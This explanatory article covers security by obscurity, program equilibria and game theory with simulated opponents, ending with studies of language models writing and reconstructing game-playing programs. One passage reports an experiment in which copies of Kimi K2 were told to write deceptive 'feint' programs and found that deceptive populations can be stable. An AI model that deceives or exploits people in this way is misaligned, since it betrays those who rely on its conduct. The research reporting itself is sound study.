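Software is harder to protect this way, because its design may contain flaws that nobody has found yet. Hiding the design makes these flaws harder to find, both for malicious hackers and for well-meaning hackers who would report them. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model which group is likely to find a flaw first. They call a system less secure if malicious hackers are more likely to find a flaw first and well-meaning hackers are less likely to.

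In the simplest model, two hackers each choose whether to search an open system, which costs nothing to examine, or a closed one, which costs k. A hacker who searches a system alone always finds the flaw first. If both search the same system, the more skilled hacker is more likely to find it first. Each hacker may be good or bad, and finding the flaw is worth more to a bad hacker, who can exploit or sell it, than to a good one, who reports it.

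A hacker who values success at V chooses the closed system if

V × (chance of success there − chance of success at the open system) > k.

Suppose k, the cost of examining a closed system, is 2, and success is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 4 to a good one. The bad hacker chooses the closed system if it improves his chance of success by more than 20 percentage points, while the good one needs an improvement of more than 50 points. The cost therefore discourages good hackers more than bad ones.

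Park and Park extend this to many hackers whose motivation varies, where bad hackers tend to be more motivated. In one of their examples, the average motivation is 2 for bad hackers and 1 for good ones. If there are 20 bad and 80 good hackers, and only those with a motivation above 4 think the closed system is worth examining, then on average about 2.7 bad hackers and 1.5 good ones would choose it. Bad hackers would make up 65% of those examining the closed system but 18% of those examining the open one.

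The closed system still has an advantage because fewer people examine it, so perhaps nobody will find its flaw. Park and Park prove that this advantage becomes too small to matter when there are enough hackers. If an average of five hackers independently choose to examine a system, the chance that nobody examines it is at most about 0.7%.

How many hackers are enough depends on how much the two groups differ in average motivation. Park and Park calculate that 6 to 28 are enough when good hackers are on average half as motivated as bad ones, depending on the cost of examining the closed system and how much skill matters. When the averages are 1.9 and 2, the range is 15 to 4,303. These are cautious upper limits, so the true numbers are probably lower.

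The result assumes that good and bad hackers are equally skilled and that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost. If everyone faced even a small cost, the proof for very large numbers of hackers could fail, though Park and Park expect open systems to remain safer in realistic cases. The closed system must also be worth attacking. In the two-hacker model, the result can fail if examining the closed system costs more than half of what a bad hacker would gain, because both hackers may then leave it alone.

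The model also doesn't cover what happens after someone finds the flaw. Park and Park note that AI tools now find flaws faster than developers can fix them, leaving a growing backlog. They argue that this strengthens the case for openness, because good hackers gain less from reporting flaws that nobody fixes, while bad ones may find flaws easier to exploit. But the backlog also weakens the assumption that a system is safe if a good hacker finds the flaw first, since criminals may find the same flaw before anyone fixes it.

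Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical test of the question, because nobody can observe how often criminals would have broken into a closed system if it had been open. Their argument also doesn't extend easily to airports. Many people look for flaws in software in order to report them, but hardly anyone tests an airport's patrols uninvited. The case for publishing patrol odds depends instead on how publishing them affects attackers.

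## Programs that opponents can simulate

An attacker has to watch an airport for weeks to estimate how often the police guard each terminal. If a program chose the patrols and he had a copy of it, he could make the estimate by running the program as many times as he liked. Opening a program to inspection can seriously harm its owner, but it can also give others a reason to trust the program.

### Programs that read each other

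*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives the traditional payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player can gain by submitting a different one. If both players submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else, both get 3. A player who switched to another program would face a defector and get at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

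This program is fragile, because it defects against a program that differs from it by a single space. It could run the other program instead of comparing the text, but if both programs start that way, neither ever finishes. In Oesterheld's 2019 solution, each program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average, always in cooperation. Someone who submits a program that always defects gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2.

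### A program's odds and its draw

Often only one side can examine the other, and doing so takes time and money. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study a game between Alice and a robot that Bob sends to play for him. Before she plays, Alice can pay a fixed price to simulate the robot. What she learns depends on whether she can reproduce its random numbers.

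Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against Bob's robot, which chooses each action with probability 1/3. If she can reproduce its random numbers, she can predict its action and win every time. Otherwise, she learns only that each action is equally likely, which doesn't help her choose.

Bob could instead roll a die at home and, depending on the result, send a simpler robot that always plays rock, always plays paper or always plays scissors. The overall odds of each move are the same, but Alice can now use either kind of simulation to find out exactly what the robot will do. To hide his move, Bob has to let the robot choose at random, using a source of random numbers that Alice can't reproduce.

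### Paying to learn the draw

In Kovařík and colleagues' main example, Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000, which he can use to make a $40,000 profit. His robot either cooperates and splits the profit or defects and keeps her money. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

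If Alice can't examine the robot, Bob does best to send one that defects, so she walks out and both get 0.

Now suppose she can pay 2 to learn the robot's draw. If she always paid, Bob would always cooperate. But then she could save the money by trusting him blindly, which would tempt him to defect. So in equilibrium both randomise. Let d be the probability that the robot defects and s the probability that Alice simulates it. Trusting blindly earns her 20(1 − d) − 100d on average, and simulating earns her 20(1 − d) − 2, because she walks out if she sees that the robot will defect. These are equal when d is 2%. Bob gets 20 if the robot cooperates and 100(1 − s) on average if it defects, which are equal when s is 80%. Alice then averages 17.6 and Bob averages 20, so both are much better off than without simulation.

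If the price falls from 2 to 1, Bob defects only 1% of the time, but Alice still simulates 80% of the time. Her probability of simulating stays the same because it has to leave Bob indifferent, and his payoffs haven't changed. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) shows that, in general, the simulating player's probabilities stay fixed as the price changes, except at a limited number of prices, while the other player's probabilities adjust.

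They also proved that learning the draw helps in a broad class of games, those in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the simulated player could publicly commit to a single action. In these games, apart from some cases with tied payoffs, simulation always adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, as long as the simulator gives up little enough payoff to run it.

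The bad equilibrium may also remain. If Alice expects the robot to cooperate less than 10% of the time, simulating it costs her more than she expects to gain, so she walks out without simulating it. The results also hold only if the robot can't tell a simulation from the real game and Bob doesn't replace it after Alice has examined it.

### Paying to learn only the odds

Suppose instead that Alice can't reproduce the robot's random numbers. If it cooperates with probability q, trusting it is worth 20q − 100(1 − q), or 120q − 100. She should trust it if q is at least 100/120, or about 83.3%.

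Bob therefore has no reason to send a robot that always cooperates. If he lowers the rate to 99%, Alice will still trust the robot after seeing its odds, and he gains from the occasional theft. He can lower the rate as far as 83.3%, which raises his average from 20 to 33.3. This is below the 85% at which Alice would earn back the 2 she paid, but she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust the robot, so it doesn't affect her choice.

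Since Bob never sends a robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time, Alice gains nothing on average by trusting it and would lose 2 by paying to look. So she doesn't look, Bob sends a robot that always defects, and she walks out as before.

Letting Alice look for free wouldn't solve this problem. Bob would be like a Stackelberg leader who publishes his odds, and he would choose odds that left her with almost nothing. He couldn't do this when she learned the draw, because she would walk out whenever the robot was about to defect.

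### Partial trust

Alice has more reason to look if she has a good alternative to full trust. In another version of the game, she can secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice trusts partly | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Partial trust is worth 10q − 25(1 − q), or 35q − 25, to Alice. Full trust is worth more only if q is above 75/85, or about 88.2%. At that rate, Bob averages 29.4 from full trust. If he went lower, Alice would switch to partial trust, which could earn him at most 14.3. He therefore stops at 88.2%, which leaves Alice with an average of 5.9.

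If Bob always sent this robot, Alice wouldn't need to look, since partial trust would also earn her 5.9. So in equilibrium, 8% of the time he sends a robot that always defects. Blind partial trust then loses her an extra 25 × 8% = 2 on average, which equals the price of simulation. She simulates the robot 31% of the time and either trusts it fully or walks out, depending on what she finds. The rest of the time, she chooses partial trust without looking. Alice averages 3.4 and Bob 17.2, compared with 0 each without simulation. By the same calculation, this equilibrium exists as long as the price is below about 4.8.

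Partial trust has to offer a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust. If Alice lent half as much, she would gain 10 or lose 50, and Bob could again lower the rate to 83.3% and leave her with no expected gain. Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the odds helps both sides in any game of this kind if the intermediate option is good enough and full trust is valuable enough to Bob.

Alice also has to hide which kind of trust she has chosen. If the robot could see her choice, Bob could program it to defect every time against partial trust and to cooperate 83.3% of the time after full trust. Partial trust would then lose her 25, her only real alternative to full trust would be walking out, and she would have no reason to pay for a simulation. More generally, Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every finite game where the simulated side sees the other's move before responding, and never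 chooses a response when another would be better for both, learning the simulated side's odds never adds an equilibrium that improves on the old ones for both sides.

### Choosing a project together

Learning the odds can also help two players who must coordinate as well as trust each other. In one of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each choose one of two projects or stay out. A player who stays out gets 1, and a player who chooses a project gets 0 unless the other chooses the same one.

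If they choose the same project, they play a trust game. They each get 20 if Bob cooperates, but if he defects, he gets 40 and Alice loses 99. If Alice walks out, Bob loses 99, and she gets 10 from the first project or 9 from the second. Without simulation, Bob would be tempted to defect in either project, so Alice would walk out. Bob therefore stays out, and so does Alice.

When Alice can simulate Bob's robot, Bob can usually send one that chooses the first project and cooperates just often enough for Alice to trust it. Occasionally he sends a similar robot that chooses the second project, which is slightly better for him because he can defect a little more often there. This gives Alice a reason to simulate the robot, since she needs to know which project it will choose. If simulation costs 1, Alice's average payoff is about 8.9 and Bob's is about 21.7.

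This equilibrium is unstable. If Bob chose the second project too often, Alice would simulate every time. He would then always choose the second project, so she would no longer have a reason to simulate, and both would go back to staying out.

Kovařík and colleagues also show that it is NP-hard to tell in general whether learning the odds will help. There is probably no fast method that works for every game, because it would also solve a large class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof combines a game in which simulation certainly allows a good outcome with one that may already have an equally good equilibrium. Simulation helps only if that equilibrium doesn't exist, and finding out whether it exists is known to be NP-hard.

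Games are often easier to analyse when simulation uses few resources and reveals the outcome of the opponent's random draw. Unless some payoffs happen to be equal, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

### When simulation does harm

In a zero-sum game, the ability to learn the draw can't hurt the player who has it or help her opponent. In other games it can hurt her, even if it is free and she doesn't have to use it. The 2023 paper gives this example, with Alice's payoff first:

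| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice: Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, so without simulation Alice plays Down and gets 2. If Bob expects her to simulate his robot, he sends one that plays Right. She then plays Up and gets 1, while he gets 2. Alice is worse off because Bob knows what she can find out, like the player in the card-guessing game whose rival knew he had seen the card.

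Simulation can also hurt both sides. In another example from the 2023 paper, Alice proposes a business that would earn her and Bob 100 each. Bob would keep his share in an account protected by a random four-letter password. If Alice stole the money, she would have 200 and he would have −10. If she guessed the wrong password, she would go to jail, for a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she won't guess, and Bob can safely agree to the business. But if she can pay less than 100 to simulate Bob and learn the password, she will do so and steal the money. Bob therefore refuses, and each loses the 100 they would have earned.

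Both players can also lose out when simulating reduces the simulator's payoff too little. Kovařík and colleagues describe a kind of game that is unfair to one player if she never simulates the other, and unfair to the other if she always does. If both can refuse to play, they benefit only when simulating reduces her payoff enough that she doesn't do it every time, but not so much that she never does.

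### Cooperation that depends on a secret

If simulation revealed only the odds, Alice would learn that every password was equally likely, and Bob's money would be safe. The 2024 paper uses this difference to prove that learning the odds can help both sides in games where learning the draw can't. Its example adds two rules to the partial-trust game.

The first is that either player can refuse to take part, which gives both −200. The second is that after the game, Bob has to protect his money with one of three passwords. The account holds everything he has above −200, so even if Alice walks out and he earns nothing, it holds 200. Alice can leave the account alone or guess the password. If the account holds x and she guesses right, she gains x + 1 and Bob loses x + 1, where the extra 1 stands for her satisfaction and his annoyance. If she guesses wrong, she loses 2(x + 1) and he loses nothing.

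If Bob chooses each password with probability 1/3, a guess is worth

1/3 × (x + 1) − 2/3 × 2(x + 1) = −(x + 1)

to Alice, so she leaves the account alone. Without simulation, the two can therefore end up where they did in the original game, with Alice walking out and both getting 0.

Suppose Alice can learn the draw for 0.1. She would then know the password and always gain by using it. If Bob earned u in the game, the account holds u + 200 and he loses u + 201, which leaves him with −201 however well he did. He would rather refuse to take part and get −200. Kovařík and colleagues show that he refuses at least 90% of the time in every equilibrium, so both players average far below 0.

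If a simulation lowers Alice's payoff by 0.1 and shows her only the odds that the robot cooperates, she learns nothing useful about the password. The partial-trust equilibrium therefore still works. Bob sends the always-defecting robot only 0.4% of the time, because simulating lowers Alice's payoff by less than before. Alice averages about 5.8 and Bob 17.2.

The numbers are contrived, but any program that generates passwords or encryption keys has the same problem if someone else can reproduce its random numbers. Bob can follow Kerckhoffs's advice for ciphers and reveal how his robot works, but only if the robot can still keep a key secret.

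### Language models that write programs for each other

For a long time, researchers studied program games mostly in theory, using programs people had written. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models read and write the programs instead.

In the researchers' first test, models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they also replaced variable and function names with random strings.

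Models made more mistakes about programs that randomise. Some of these mistakes may be unavoidable. A program that defects with probability 10% in each round will go ten rounds without defecting about 35% of the time. If the correct answer is taken from a single run, a model can use the program's exact probabilities and still predict that run wrongly.

In the second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Before rewriting its program, each copy could read the one its opponent had used in the previous stage. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid picking up coins, and a player loses points when the opponent picks up a coin of that player's colour. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or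 exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

GPT-4o then read the programs alongside Kimi K2's private descriptions of its strategies, and labelled a program a feint if it seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. The copies rarely wrote feints unless instructed to deceive, and those with such instructions didn't do substantially better than their opponents. So the experiment gives little reason to think that this model writes feints unprompted or benefits from them.

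It is harder to mislead an opponent with a program if they have the code, because they can run it and see what it does. In this experiment, the programs could read each other's current code as they played, but they did this much less after the first stage. When a copy of Kimi K2 rewrote its program, it could see only the opponent's previous one. The opponent could therefore write one program for the copy to read, then another to exploit the copy's response, much as a player might fake a bias in matching pennies.

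Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kind of copy would spread if the more successful kinds became more common. In the Coin Game, the copies that simply maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative copies was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, and all the programs came from one model, so other models may well behave differently.

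### Recovering a program from its play

Hiding a program's code may not protect it if opponents can watch it play. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could reconstruct 75 hidden programs in five games, including poker. In each of five rounds, the model watched the hidden program play 20 opponents and could write up to five more to test how the program reacted. It then tried to write a program that would behave the same way.

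The researchers scored each copy by how far its actions were from those of the original. In poker, for example, betting 90 chips instead of 100 counted as a much smaller error than folding. GPT-5, the best of twelve models, closed 72% of the distance between a simple starting program and the original, and the weakest closed 34%. GPT-5.5 cut its average distance from 0.15 to 0.08 when the researchers gave it a different coding tool and a higher reasoning setting.

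Writing test opponents helped some models more than others. In a game where snakes compete for food, GPT-5 designed a test opponent to survive for a long time so that it would show how the hidden program behaved in many situations. Weaker models often wrote opponents that did nothing.

To test how much copies help, the researchers had five models write programs to beat 20 of the originals. All five won least often when they saw only the rules of the game, more often when they saw a reconstructed copy of the opponent, and most often when they saw its true code. The copies helped the weakest models most, because the stronger ones often found a good counter-strategy just by playing.

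These tests left out poker, although programs were easiest to reconstruct in that game. They therefore don't show how much an opponent gains from knowing a poker player's strategy but not their cards.

The hidden programs were also easy targets because, as Rahmani and colleagues point out, they didn't randomise, adapt to their opponents or try to conceal their strategies. A perfect copy of such a program would predict every action it takes. If the program used random numbers that its opponent couldn't reproduce, a copy would reveal only the probability of each action. In a zero-sum game, a program with optimal probabilities would lose nothing if its opponent knew them.
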